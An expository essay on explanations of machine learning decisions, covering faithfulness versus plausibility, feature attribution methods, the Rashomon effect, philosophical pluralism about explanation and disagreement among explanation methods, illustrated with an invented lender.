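# Whether a machine learning model's decision has one true explanation, and how a plausible explanation can hide the real basis

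## What counts as an explanation of a model's decision

An explanation of a machine learning model's decision is an account of why the model gave a particular output for a particular input. Banks use such models to estimate who will repay a loan, employers use them to rank job applicants, and courts use them to estimate who will be arrested again. The people affected want reasons. Researchers have built many methods for explaining decisions, but two methods can give quite different accounts of the same decision, which raises the question of whether it has one true explanation. A company with several accounts to choose from may also give the one that sounds best, whether or not it mentions the factors that determined the decision.

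### A lender and its model

Take a lender that receives an application for a £10,000 loan. The form has twenty entries, among them an income of £30,000, two missed payments in the past year, a postcode and the time spent in the current job. The lender's model turns the twenty entries into one number, 0.46, an estimate of the probability that this applicant will default. The lender refuses everyone above 0.30, so it refuses this applicant. (The case and its figures are invented.)

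The model is a function fitted to data. The lender has records of past borrowers, each pairing the entries on a form with what happened to the loan. It picks a family of functions with adjustable numbers, called parameters, and nobody writes down a rule about incomes. Instead, a training algorithm adjusts the parameters until the outputs match the recorded outcomes as closely as it can. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, an essay by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton, points out that this procedure captures which inputs go with which outcomes, but not why. If basketballs are the only orange things in the training pictures, an image classifier may label every orange object a basketball and still score well on new pictures of the same kind.

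Reading a model's parameters can mislead, even in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. In Lipton's example of a flu risk model, the weight on vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Neural networks are much harder to interpret this way. In *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023) trained modest networks on credit data, with three layers of 128, 64 and 16 units between input and output. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs and replaces a negative result with zero. With twenty inputs, a network of that shape has about 12,000 parameters. Of these, 128 are weights on income alone, and the effect of each on the output depends on thousands of other parameters.

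The lender can see all of the model's arithmetic, which is, in a sense, a completely true account of the refusal. But it is no use to the applicant, who needs a short explanation, and any short explanation leaves things out.

### Forms of explanation

Most of the explanations on offer are post-hoc: a separate method, or the model itself, produces them after the decision.

A feature attribution gives every input a score for how much it contributed to one output. The two best-known methods are LIME and SHAP. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of the application, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. It picks the simple model $g$ that minimises $\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)+\Omega(g)$, where $\mathcal{L}$ measures the mismatch between $g$ and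 the original model $f$ in the neighbourhood $\pi_x$ of the application, and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. The weights in $g$ are the explanation, and they describe how $f$ behaves only in that neighbourhood.

SHAP, introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017), starts from a base value, the expected output when nothing is known about the applicant. It then divides the difference between the base value and the actual output among the entries. An entry's share is the change in the expected output when that entry becomes known, averaged over every order in which the entries could become known (the Shapley value, from game theory). If the lender's base value is 0.20, the shares might be +0.15 for income, +0.09 for missed payments, +0.06 for postcode and −0.04 for time in the job, which bring the output to 0.46. The applicant would read: "Your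 low income raised your estimated risk the most, followed by your missed payments and your postcode."

A counterfactual explanation names a change to the input, ideally the smallest, that would have changed the decision if everything else had stayed the same. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed it for cases like a refused loan. Using the paper's figures, our invented applicant might be told, "With an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000, you would have received the loan." This doesn't describe the inside of the model, which Wachter and colleagues count as an advantage, and anyone who can run the model can check it. Several counterfactuals can be true of one decision. For example, a smaller rise in income combined with a clean payment record might also have secured the loan. Wachter and colleagues often prefer to give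 the applicant more than one.

A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate a complex one and presented as its explanation. For example, a short decision tree fitted to a model's outputs on thousands of applications might yield the explanation that the model refuses people who earn under £35,000 and have missed a payment in the past year. The usual measure of a surrogate's quality is fidelity, the share of cases in which it gives the same output as the model. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) points out that even a surrogate with 90% fidelity is wrong about one case in ten, and that an applicant can't tell whether hers is one of them.

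One can also try to describe the internal mechanism by finding a part of the network (a circuit) that reproduces the behaviour. The explanation might then be, "One group of units combines your postcode with your missed payments, and the model approves you when that group is switched off."

Finally, the lender may ask a language model, a system that produces text, for a decision and the reasons for it. The applicant then gets a fluent explanation, such as "An income of £30,000 and two recent missed payments make this loan too risky." A language model generates text piece by piece, computing each piece from everything before it. Reasoning that comes before the answer, called the chain of thought, is therefore part of the input from which the model computes the answer. This reasoning can influence the decision, but it may not, since the model might have given the same answer without it. A justification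 that comes after the answer cannot have influenced it, and although it may still be correct, its position in the text is no reason to think so.

### Faithful and plausible

An explanation can sound reasonable without being right about the model. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) gives the standard terms for this distinction. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately represents the process that led to the output.

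A plausible explanation of a model's decision may not be faithful to how the model made it. Suppose a lender's model ignores income, and its output for one applicant depends on the last two characters of her postcode. If the lender refuses her a loan, a letter citing her low income would be false, though plausible because people expect lenders to consider income. She would probably assume a clerical error if the letter faithfully cited those two characters instead. More than one explanation of the refusal can be true. For example, her postcode may have raised her estimated risk, and she may also have received the loan if she had lived across the road, but the income explanation would still be false.

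A faithful explanation is sometimes one that nobody would have guessed. Ribeiro and colleagues applied LIME to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy on messages it had not seen in training. In their example, the words with the most weight included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. An explanation with more theological words would have been more convincing, but it would have hidden the classifier's reliance on headers.

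A rationalisation, by contrast, makes a decision look reasonable but does not report what produced it. *Fairwashing* (2019), by Ulrich Aïvodji and colleagues, uses the word for surrogate models chosen to make an unfair model look fair. Lipton cites human admissions decisions in which talk of "leadership" or "originality" often disguised racial or gender discrimination, and adds that a developer could unintentionally build a system that misleads in the same way. One way to do so is to train an explanation generator on explanations written by people. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that such training rewards plausibility but does not guarantee faithfulness.

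People can't tell whether an explanation shows the real basis for a model's decision just by reading it. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation, so human ratings measure plausibility. Testing whether explanations help users make better decisions doesn't show this either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would quickly learn when to trust the model, even though the highlights would not show how it made its decisions.

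Faithfulness also comes in degrees. An explanation that captured everything would reproduce the whole model, so some loss is unavoidable, and Jacovi and Goldberg ask for a graded standard instead of a yes or no. Such a standard requires choosing how to measure faithfulness. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, compare several existing measures. Sufficiency tests whether the output stays the same when only the inputs named in the explanation are kept. Comprehensiveness tests whether the output changes when those inputs are removed. Suppose a lender's model refuses anyone with a low income and also anyone with missed payments, and an applicant has both. The explanation "low income" scores perfectly on sufficiency because low income alone still leads to a refusal, but it fails on comprehensiveness because the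 missed payments lead to a refusal even without it. Shanklin and colleagues show that such measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders, without concluding that faithfulness is an empty idea. They think the general idea leaves open what exactly we claim about a model when we explain its decision, and that the setting (for instance, the US rule that a lender must give its principal reasons for refusing credit) can settle part of that.

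### Protected attributes and proxies

People most often fear that an explanation will leave out a protected attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or religion that the law restricts as a basis for decisions. Deleting that attribute from the data may not remove the information, because other inputs, called proxies, can carry it. A postcode or the name of a high school can be a proxy for race.

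*Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (Fagan, 2025) gives a toy example of a bank that may not refuse loans because of marital status. The bank's model uses two innocent-looking inputs, a change of surname and the number of joint bank accounts, and each accounts for half of the variation in default. When a statistician adds marital status to the model, it accounts for all of the variation, and the predictive power of the other two inputs drops to zero because they had predicted default only by indicating divorce.

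When a model relies on a proxy, a faithful explanation may not show why the proxy matters. "Your recent change of surname raised your estimated risk" is a faithful report of the bank's original model, which had no input for marital status, but it doesn't tell a divorced applicant why a surname should matter to a bank. An explanation can also wrongly cite an attribute that is only correlated with the model's inputs. Rudin considers models that predict re-arrest from age and criminal history, both of which correlate with race in the data she has worked with. A surrogate for such a model could match its outputs closely by using race, and would then give "because they are black" as the reason for a prediction that the model computed without race as an input.

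### One model or many

The claim that a decision "has no single explanation" can mean that one fixed model's decision has several explanations, or that many different models would have served the lender equally well, each with its own explanation. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the other, and the literature does not always distinguish them.

The Rashomon effect is the existence of many different models with about the same error. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures*, named it after the Japanese film in which witnesses agree on the facts but tell very different stories. With 30 variables, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for a linear equation, and typically many of these equations have errors within 1% of the best. Breiman printed three such equations, and only one variable appears in more than one of them. He also trained a small neural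 network 100 times from different random starting weights and found 32 distinct solutions with about the same test error. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) sets out the current formal version, the Rashomon set, which contains all models in a given class whose error is within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best one's.

Many models can be equally accurate because, as *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) explains, the same error rate can fall on different people. If ten models each misjudge a different one of ten applicants, all ten are 90% accurate. Noise also contributes to this effect. Two borrowers with identical forms may fare differently, so no model gets close to perfect and many reach the same accuracy. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, Rudin (2025) expects the effect to be weaker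 where the input settles the answer, such as whether a photograph contains a chair.

Equally accurate models may disagree about a loan applicant. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) notes that a bank will find it harder to justify refusing a loan if an equally accurate model would have approved it. Such models may also agree about every applicant while relying on different information. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025) describes a study by Anders and colleagues in which two credit-scoring models made identical predictions on every data point, but one relied on gender and the other on income and tax history.

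It is tempting to conclude from this pair that the refusal has two explanations. It doesn't follow. The lender ran one of the models. If it ran the one that relied on gender, then "income and tax history" is a false explanation of this refusal, though it would have been a true one had the lender deployed the other model. What the Rashomon effect does show is how little may have decided which explanation came to be true. Ley and colleagues trained 1,000 networks on each of five financial datasets, changing only the random starting weights, and found that models with nearly equal accuracy often gave inconsistent explanations. (They left out some standard techniques that might have made the networks more alike, so the spread in ordinary practice could be smaller.)

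An explanation method can give different reasons for the same decision by a single fixed model. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a credit model that refuses a loan to an applicant called Alice. One SHAP run lists the credit amount, her existing credit lines and the loan's duration as the top three factors. A second run, on the same trained model and the same application, lists savings, checking account and credit history. The model's prediction is confident and does not change between runs. The lists differ because SHAP fills in the entries it treats as unknown with values from a random sample of other people's records.

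The disagreement between the two SHAP runs is alarming for Alice, but it is only weak evidence that her refusal has two true explanations. Once someone fixes the population from which the values are drawn, SHAP's target is a single set of numbers, and the two runs are rough estimates of it. A larger sample would bring them closer together, but it would not settle which population to use, or whether to use SHAP rather than LIME or a counterfactual. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) argue that nothing in the model settles these choices either. They say that a complicated function generally has no "true internal reason" for an expert to find.

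## Philosophical arguments for and against a single true explanation

Philosophers were arguing about whether an event has one true explanation long before anyone asked this about neural networks, and most of their arguments also apply to a model's decision to refuse a loan. The case against a single true explanation begins with how people ask for explanations.

### Why-questions and contrasts

In *The Scientific Image* (1980), Bas van Fraassen treats an explanation as an answer to a why-question, and he thinks a why-question is incomplete until we know which alternatives the speaker has in mind. "Why did Adam eat the apple?" can mean why he ate the apple and not some other fruit, or why he ate it instead of handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" explains why he didn't hand it back, but not why he chose the apple. Van Fraassen calls the set of alternatives the contrast class, X,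 and writes the full question as "Why P, in contrast to the other members of X?"

Whether an explanation exists can depend on the contrast class. Van Fraassen's example is a mayor with paresis, a disease that some people with untreated syphilis develop. If his mother asks why he has it and his brothers don't, the answer is that he had untreated syphilis. But if everyone at his country club also had untreated syphilis, that can't explain why he fell ill and the other members didn't, and van Fraassen says that nothing else explains it either.

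A refused applicant may likewise have several questions. She may want to know why the lender refused her but approved her neighbour. Their postcode can't explain the difference, since they share it, but her lower income might. Or she may want to know why the same lender approved her two years ago, when she had the same address and salary. The answer may then be the payments she has missed since. Both answers can be true of the same decision by the same model.

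What counts as a good explanation also depends on the questioner's interests. Van Fraassen borrows an example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson, in which a physician attributes a road death to multiple haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a faulty brake block and a town planner to tall shrubbery at the bend. The planner holds the brakes fixed and imagines lower shrubs, while the carriage-builder holds the shrubs fixed and imagines better brakes. Van Fraassen concludes that in a sense nobody can combine the two answers, because each varies what the other keeps constant. Still, it can be true both that better brakes would have prevented the crash and that lower shrubs would have.

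Potochnik, in *Scientific Explanation*, argues that explanations can differ even when the event and the contrast are the same. For example, vampire bats that have fed well regurgitate blood for bats that haven't, and biologists may ask why they share selectively instead of not sharing at all. One answer is that unsuccessful hunters run such a high risk of starving that sharers do better in the long run, because others later share with them. Another would describe how the habit passes from one generation to the next, perhaps through genes or because young bats learn it from the adults that raise them. A biologist who studies inheritance has no use for the first answer, and one who studies natural selection has little use for the second. The explanations also differ in detail, since the one based on selection models the costs and benefits of sharing at length, whereas the one based on inheritance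 can compress them into one number.

Potochnik thinks an account that combined both answers would be worse for both audiences, and even mistaken, because the added detail would suggest that the advantage of sharing depends on how bats inherit the habit. This is the weakest step in her argument, since a long explanation can obscure the important point without saying anything false, and she leaves its full defence for another occasion. But pluralism doesn't depend on this step, because it requires only that different people can want different true things. Potochnik also builds that claim into a broadly causal account of explanation in *Causal Patterns and Adequate Explanations*.

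Both philosophers limit which answers are acceptable. For van Fraassen, context selects only among factors that are scientifically relevant to the event, and Potochnik says that the facts do not change with our interests. If a lender's model has no input for shoe size or any proxy for it, the lender can't explain a refusal by the applicant's shoe size, no matter who asks or why.

### Two sufficient grounds for one refusal

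Even a fully specified question can have more than one answer when several causes are each enough to produce the outcome. Philosophers call this overdetermination. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who earns less than £30,000 and also anyone whose postcode is on a list. If an applicant earns £26,000 and lives at a listed postcode, her income and her postcode are each enough for a refusal, so either can be given as the reason.

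Under the common "but-for" test, a factor explains an outcome only if the outcome would have been different without it. If we raise her income to £40,000, the lender still refuses her because of her postcode, and if we take her postcode off the list instead, it still refuses her because of her income. By this test, neither factor explains the refusal, which is odd because the lender had grounds for refusing her.

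The sufficiency test, by contrast, is happy with either one, because her income was enough by itself and so was her postcode.

A third approach divides the credit, as SHAP does with Shapley values. Let $v(S)$ be the probability that the lender refuses when we know only the entries in $S$, and let $r$ be the share of all applicants that it refuses. Then $v(\varnothing)=r$, and

$$v(\{\text{income}\})=v(\{\text{postcode}\})=v(\{\text{income, postcode}\})=1,$$

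because either entry guarantees a refusal. If we learn her income first, it raises the probability from $r$ to 1 and leaves nothing for the postcode to add. If we learn her postcode first, the postcode gets all the credit. Averaging over the two orders gives each entry $(1-r)/2$, or half of the total. The split would be equal even if the income rule caught a third of all applicants and the postcode list caught one in a thousand.

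The answers "neither", "either" and "half each" all follow from the same facts about which applicants the lender's rule refuses. They conflict only if each is treated as the only answer to "What was the cause?"

A lender could use this ambiguity to hide the postcode list. It could truthfully tell the applicant that her postcode made no difference in her case, since it would have refused her anyway, and that her income was enough to rule her out. She could read both statements without learning that the list exists, which is probably what she would most want to know if the listed postcodes are a proxy for race.

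### The realist case

A realist about mechanism will consider much of this irrelevant, because the model ran one definite computation on this application, and an account of that computation is either true or false. The philosopher David Lewis held a general version of this view, which Potochnik quotes and rejects. Lewis thought that the explanation of an event is the whole truth about its causal history, and that the explanations people actually give are parts of it.

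Van Fraassen argues that explaining must mean picking out a few salient factors, because a complete description of even a small region of the causal net is almost always impossible. Nobody could write down the whole causal history of a road accident, for example. His argument is much weaker for a neural network, because a lender that uses one can see all of its arithmetic.

Knowing the mechanism can also settle questions that the inputs and outputs leave open. Suppose the lender's rule runs as a short program that checks income first and stops as soon as an applicant fails. The program never looked up our applicant's postcode, so her income produced the refusal and her postcode did not. A second program that checked the postcode first would make the same decision about every applicant, but the true explanation of this refusal would be different. This supports the realist, although it doesn't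 help the applicant much, because both programs refuse everyone with a listed postcode. The argument also depends on the program running its checks in order. In a network, one unit might respond to low income and another to a listed postcode, with a later unit that responds to either. Both signals would reach the later unit, so the mechanism would again give no reason to choose one factor over the other as the explanation.

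Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that a full listing of a model's computation explains its decision, even if the listing is too complex for us to understand. They are rejecting the usual reply to the realist, which is that such a listing is true but explains nothing to a person. Their example is an 18-layer network that rates the density of breast tissue, trained on 41,479 mammograms. Its classification of an image can be deduced from the numbers that encode the image, every weight and connection in the network, and the rule that an image goes to the most probable class. On the best-known account of scientific explanation, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim set out in the 1940s, to explain something is to deduce it from laws and particular facts. A deduction with millions of premises is hard to follow, but it still counts as an explanation on this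 account.

In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli grants that a network is formally a "mathematical glass box", in which one can inspect every operation. But a formal account doesn't show what the parts contribute to the decision, so it can't explain how the system reached its conclusion in a particular case. He compares networks to a class of phenomena that the psychologist David Marr described in the 1970s, in which so many processes act at once that their interaction "is its own simplest description".

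Some of this dispute is about the word "explanation", but it matters more which questions the listing can settle. Anyone who has the listing can run it to find out what the model would have done with any other application, but it doesn't determine which few facts to put in a letter. Erasmus and colleagues also allow explanations at several levels, from electrical circuits through units and connections to a bare description of inputs and outputs. All of these can be true of one run of the model. Because there was one definite computation, an explanation can be wrong about it, but that doesn't show that only one explanation can be right.

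### Fixing the question first

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes a position between the pluralists and the realists. (The title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found responses to human emotion in a dead fish.) The paper agrees with the pluralists that a network has no single correct explanation, but argues that which explanation is best is an objective matter once we have made three choices.

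The first choice is the set of queries that the explanation should answer, with a weight for each, written as a distribution $\mu$. A query can be about what the model does, or about what it would do if someone changed an input or an internal value. We then choose the class of admissible explanations, $\mathcal{E}$, which might contain short rules, lists of inputs or circuits. Finally we choose a measure of error, $D$. If $\mathfrak{C}$ is the model together with the inputs of interest, $q(\mathfrak{C})$ is the true answer to query $q$, and $S_e(q)$ is the answer that explanation $e$ implies, then the risk of $e$ is its average error:

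$$L_\mu(e)=\mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\big[D\big(q(\mathfrak{C}),\,S_e(q)\big)\big].$$

The best explanation is the member of $\mathcal{E}$ with the lowest risk. The task is identifiable if exactly one member has the lowest risk, apart from differences we agreed in advance to ignore. If several tie, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one.

We can apply this to the lender with two rules, using four candidate explanations and four queries about the applicant who earns £26,000. Every query has the same weight, and each wrong answer counts as an error of 1.

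| Candidate explanation | As she applied | Income of £40,000 | Postcode off the list | Both changes | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lender refuses on low income only | refuse | approve | refuse | approve | 1/4 |
| The lender refuses on postcode only | refuse | refuse | approve | approve | 1/4 |
| The lender refuses everyone | refuse | refuse | refuse | refuse | 1/4 |
| The lender refuses on either ground | refuse | refuse | refuse | approve | 0 |
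| *What the lender would in fact do* | refuse | refuse | refuse | approve | |

If we ask only what happened to her actual application, all four candidates fit perfectly. Asking about the two single changes as well eliminates "income only" and "postcode only", but not "refuses everyone". We must also ask about the double change to leave only one candidate. So whether this refusal has a unique best explanation depends on how much we ask about it.

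The same table shows how a lender could rig the result. If the lender asks only about her application as it stood and the same application with a different postcode, "income only" answers both queries correctly and ties with "either ground", so the lender can publish it with a perfect score. The lender could also refuse to consider any explanation that mentions postcodes. "Income only" and "refuses everyone" then tie for first place, but each has a risk of 1/4 on the full set of queries, and this leftover error is a sign that something is missing from the admissible class. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* concedes that its framework can't stop anyone from choosing queries that favour a preferred explanation. It asks people to declare their choices so that readers can at least see which queries were left out.

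The paper describes a similar case inside a model. An input $X$ is 0 or 1, two internal nodes $A$ and $B$ each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. To test a proposed circuit, one sets every node outside it to 0 and checks whether the output still matches the model's. The circuits $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A,B\}$ all pass. Preferring the simplest hypothesis, as scientists often do to break ties, rules out only $\{A,B\}$, the one circuit that includes both working parts. It gives no reason to choose between $\{A\}$ and $\{B\}$, because swapping the two nodes leaves the model unchanged.

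Queries that set $A$ or $B$ directly do help. Forcing $A$ to 1 while the input is 0 makes the model output 1. The explanation that only $B$ matters predicts 0, so it fails. Forcing $B$ to 1 eliminates $\{A\}$ in the same way. Only $\{A,B\}$ predicts the output correctly for every query. More generally, if some admissible explanation predicts the output exactly for all the queries, adding queries can shrink the set of perfect explanations but never enlarge it.

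This result helps realists, who believe that a network implements one true algorithm, but they still need evidence that singles out that algorithm. Experiments on small networks have found that the usual evidence often doesn't. The nodes to force were obvious in the toy model, but in a large network the redundant routes may operate only in some contexts, and nobody knows in advance which interventions would separate them. The framework is also compatible with Bordt and colleagues' view that a complicated function has no single true internal reason, since it offers uniqueness only relative to a declared set of queries, explanations and errors.

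### Whether people do any better

A different objection is that people can't give true explanations of their own decisions either, so it is unfair to expect them of machines. The classic evidence comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). The researchers asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons. Nearly everyone denied it when asked directly whether position might have mattered.

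In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, some chosen to prompt particular answers in a later task. For example, "ocean-moon" was meant to make students think of Tide when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such prompts, the share of intended answers rose from 10% to 20%. When asked why they had said Tide, students gave reasons like "My mother uses Tide" and almost never mentioned the word pairs, although nearly all of them could still recall nearly all the pairs.

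Nisbett and Wilson suggest that people answer such questions by judging which causes would be plausible. Their best evidence is an experiment in which 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, where a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a description of the baby's messy crib. The omission had no detectable effect on the scene's emotional impact, yet 86% of those who had read the description said it had increased the impact. Readers whose copies lacked it predicted almost the same effect as the others reported. Those who had read the description seem to have had no better source of information than those who were guessing.

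Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge that the prompts may have been only one of several causes, so a student who named a different cause may have named a more important one. They also acknowledge that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position because they didn't want to look silly. The experiments don't show that people can never report their reasons accurately, and the researchers chose situations in which they expected people to go wrong (though they were often wrong themselves about which factors would matter). Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe the article as perhaps the most cited in recent consciousness research, but could find no experimental programme that was continuing its work. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects that the position of the stockings was a cause of the shoppers' decision process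 and not a part of it, so failing to notice it does not discredit introspection. That may be a sound defence of introspection, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to know what influenced the choice.

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, use evidence that human decision-making is opaque to argue that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistically high standard. Hill opposes this conclusion in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*. He breaks the argument into two premises, that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision makers and that, if so, it is a mistake to want opaque AI to be more transparent. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a double standard, and identify two kinds of situation in which algorithms should be held to a higher standard than humans.

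The second premise looks doubtful even if the first is true. If loan officers invent their reasons, a bank doesn't solve that problem by buying a model whose explanations are also invented. Models can also be tested in a way that loan officers can't. Nisbett and Wilson could detect the effect of their word pairs only by comparing groups, and couldn't say which individual students the pairs had influenced. A lender can change one entry in a single person's application and run the model again to check its explanation, and fairness seems a poor reason to skip that test.

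Zerilli, writing alone, is lenient about the form an explanation should take. People explain one another's actions by citing beliefs and desires, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett observed that the same approach works on a chess computer. If we treat it as a player that knows the rules and wants to win, we can predict its moves without knowing anything about its circuits. Zerilli argues that roughly this kind of explanation is often enough for judging whether a model's decision was justified, even if it is incomplete and doesn't describe how the network computes. But he requires the explanation to track how the system behaves, and this condition can expose a rationalisation. For example, "The model regards low incomes as risky" would fail if changing people's incomes never changed the model's output.

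### Refuting an explanation without a replacement

We can call an explanation false without having the true one to compare it with. Otherwise, a dishonest lender could use the pluralist arguments to answer any complaint, saying that there are many ways to explain a decision and this was one of them.

But we can check an explanation's consequences without knowing which explanation is right. Harding, Gerstenberg and Icard (2025), in *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, build on the idea that explaining means answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. An explanation that implies a wrong answer to such a question is false in that respect. Nisbett and Wilson could only guess that shoppers preferred the stockings on the right because people were used to looking at everything before they chose. Yet they could be certain that a shopper who said she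 chose her pair for its better quality was wrong, because the pairs were identical.

Suppose the lender writes to the applicant who earns £26,000, "We refused you solely because of your income, and your postcode played no part in our rule." Someone reruns her application with an income of £40,000 and the same postcode, and the lender's system refuses it again. The letter is false whether the correct account of overdetermination is "neither", "either" or "half each", because none of them makes income the sole cause.

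The test must match the claim. The rerun refutes "with an income of £40,000 you would have received the loan", but not "your income was enough to rule you out". To refute the second claim, one would hold her income at £26,000, vary the other entries and look for an approval. Someone who relied on the but-for test alone would rule out income, then postcode, and conclude that the refusal had no cause.

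Van Fraassen raises a deeper difficulty. He argues that the truth of a counterfactual statement depends partly on context, because it depends on what we hold fixed. If someone had lit the fuse, there would have been an explosion if everything else stayed the same, but not if we assume that anyone there would have disconnected the fuse before lighting it. This is a serious problem for claims about an applicant's life, because if she earned £40,000 she might also have a different job and address. It is much less serious for claims about a model, because the tester can change the income entry, leave the other entries alone and report having done so. The test shows what the model outputs for a stated input, and it needn't settle how her life would have gone.

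Counterfactual tests can't do much to expose an explanation that is true but incomplete. "Your income was enough to rule you out" passes every test because it is correct, but it still hides the list of postcodes. To discover the list, the applicant would have to ask about something not covered in the letter, such as whether the lender would also refuse someone at her address who earned £40,000.

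## Comparisons of explanation methods on the same decision

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 said they almost always run several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen two explanations of a loan refusal, one counting bankruptcy towards the refusal and the other counting it against. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare the raw scores, because the methods use different scales. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction.

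Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, is the share of the top $k$ features that two explanations have in common:

$$\frac{|\text{top}_k(E_a)\cap \text{top}_k(E_b)|}{k}.$$

Three stricter versions also require the shared features to have the same rank, the same sign, or both. The other two measures compare how the explanations order a chosen set of features. One uses rank correlation (1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones), and the other uses the share of feature pairs that both explanations put in the same order.

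They applied the measures to eight models and four datasets: records of 4,937 defendants from COMPAS, a tool that scores the risk of reoffending; records of 1,000 German loan applicants; news articles; and photographs. They compared six explanation methods. LIME and KernelSHAP (a form of SHAP that works on any model) run the model on altered inputs. The other four use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as an input changes. The method called Gradient uses this rate directly, SmoothGrad averages it over noisy copies of the input, Gradient×Input multiplies it by the input's value, and Integrated Gradients adds it up along a path from a baseline to the input.

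Every comparison used the same model and the same prediction. For a neural network trained on the COMPAS data, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants. On news articles, most pairs gave fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words the same rank. On photographs, the correlation was 0.90 between LIME and KernelSHAP, measured over regions of the image, but 0.001 between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, measured over pixels. Sampling noise probably does not explain the disagreement, because the researchers increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much.

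Some of these measures need to be compared with the agreement expected by chance. The COMPAS data has only seven features, so any two top-five lists share at least three, and random lists would share 71% of their features on average. Agreement may be lower on data with more features partly because there are more ways to differ, as Krishna and colleagues point out for the German loans.

In the same study, 25 people, about half of them academics, chose between conflicting explanations of COMPAS predictions. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it, and Gradient×Input in 7%. Participants often cited a method's theory or its recent publication (33%), or said that one explanation matched their intuition better (32%). Matching intuition is a test of plausibility, so it would favour a good rationalisation. Of the 14 participants who had met such disagreements at work, 50%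 relied on personal rules of thumb and 36% described no way to resolve the conflict. The paper's figure of 86% combines these two groups, which total 12 people.

### More choices within one model

Bordt and colleagues ran simulations to show how much choice the person supplying an explanation has. They trained a model made of many small decision trees to predict whether people earn over $50,000. They then explained one person's prediction using two versions of SHAP, LIME, and DiCE, a method based on counterfactuals. SHAP gave age a large score, while DiCE gave its largest score to capital gains.

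One study found more than 100 counterfactual explanations for each person in the German loan data. These can all be true at once, but a lender can still leave out the awkward ones.

Changing the reference dataset, the people SHAP compares the applicant with, can have an even larger effect. In a toy example with two population groups, Bordt and colleagues explained the same point twice, once against its own group and once against everybody. The attribution moved almost entirely from one feature to the other. A lender could use this to hide a postcode's influence. If it compares an applicant only with people who share her postcode, swapping her postcode for theirs changes nothing, so SHAP gives the postcode a score of exactly zero.

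Explanation methods for images have similar settings. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a benchmark on radar images of floods, describes earlier work in which researchers covered parts of a picture with a grey square and recorded how the model's output changed. Changing the size of the square moved the area that the explanation highlighted.

### Different quantities

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, reply that many of these comparisons are between different quantities, so "it would be strange if they agreed". A simple case shows why. Suppose a lender estimates risk with a linear model that has two inputs,

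$$f = 0.60 - 0.01\times\text{income in thousands} + 0.05\times\text{missed payments}.$$

The model outputs 0.40 for an applicant with an income of £30,000 and two missed payments. It outputs 0.225 for the average applicant, who earns £40,000 and has missed 0.5 payments. The explanation methods disagree about this model even though nothing in it is hidden.

| Method | Income | Missed payments | Meaning of the scores |
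|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | −0.01 | +0.05 | Effect of £1,000 more, or of one more missed payment |
| Gradient×Input | −0.30 | +0.10 | Difference from someone with no income and no missed payments |
| SHAP, all applicants | +0.10 | +0.075 | Difference from the average applicant |
| SHAP, applicants who earn £30,000 | 0 | +0.075 | Difference from people with the same income |

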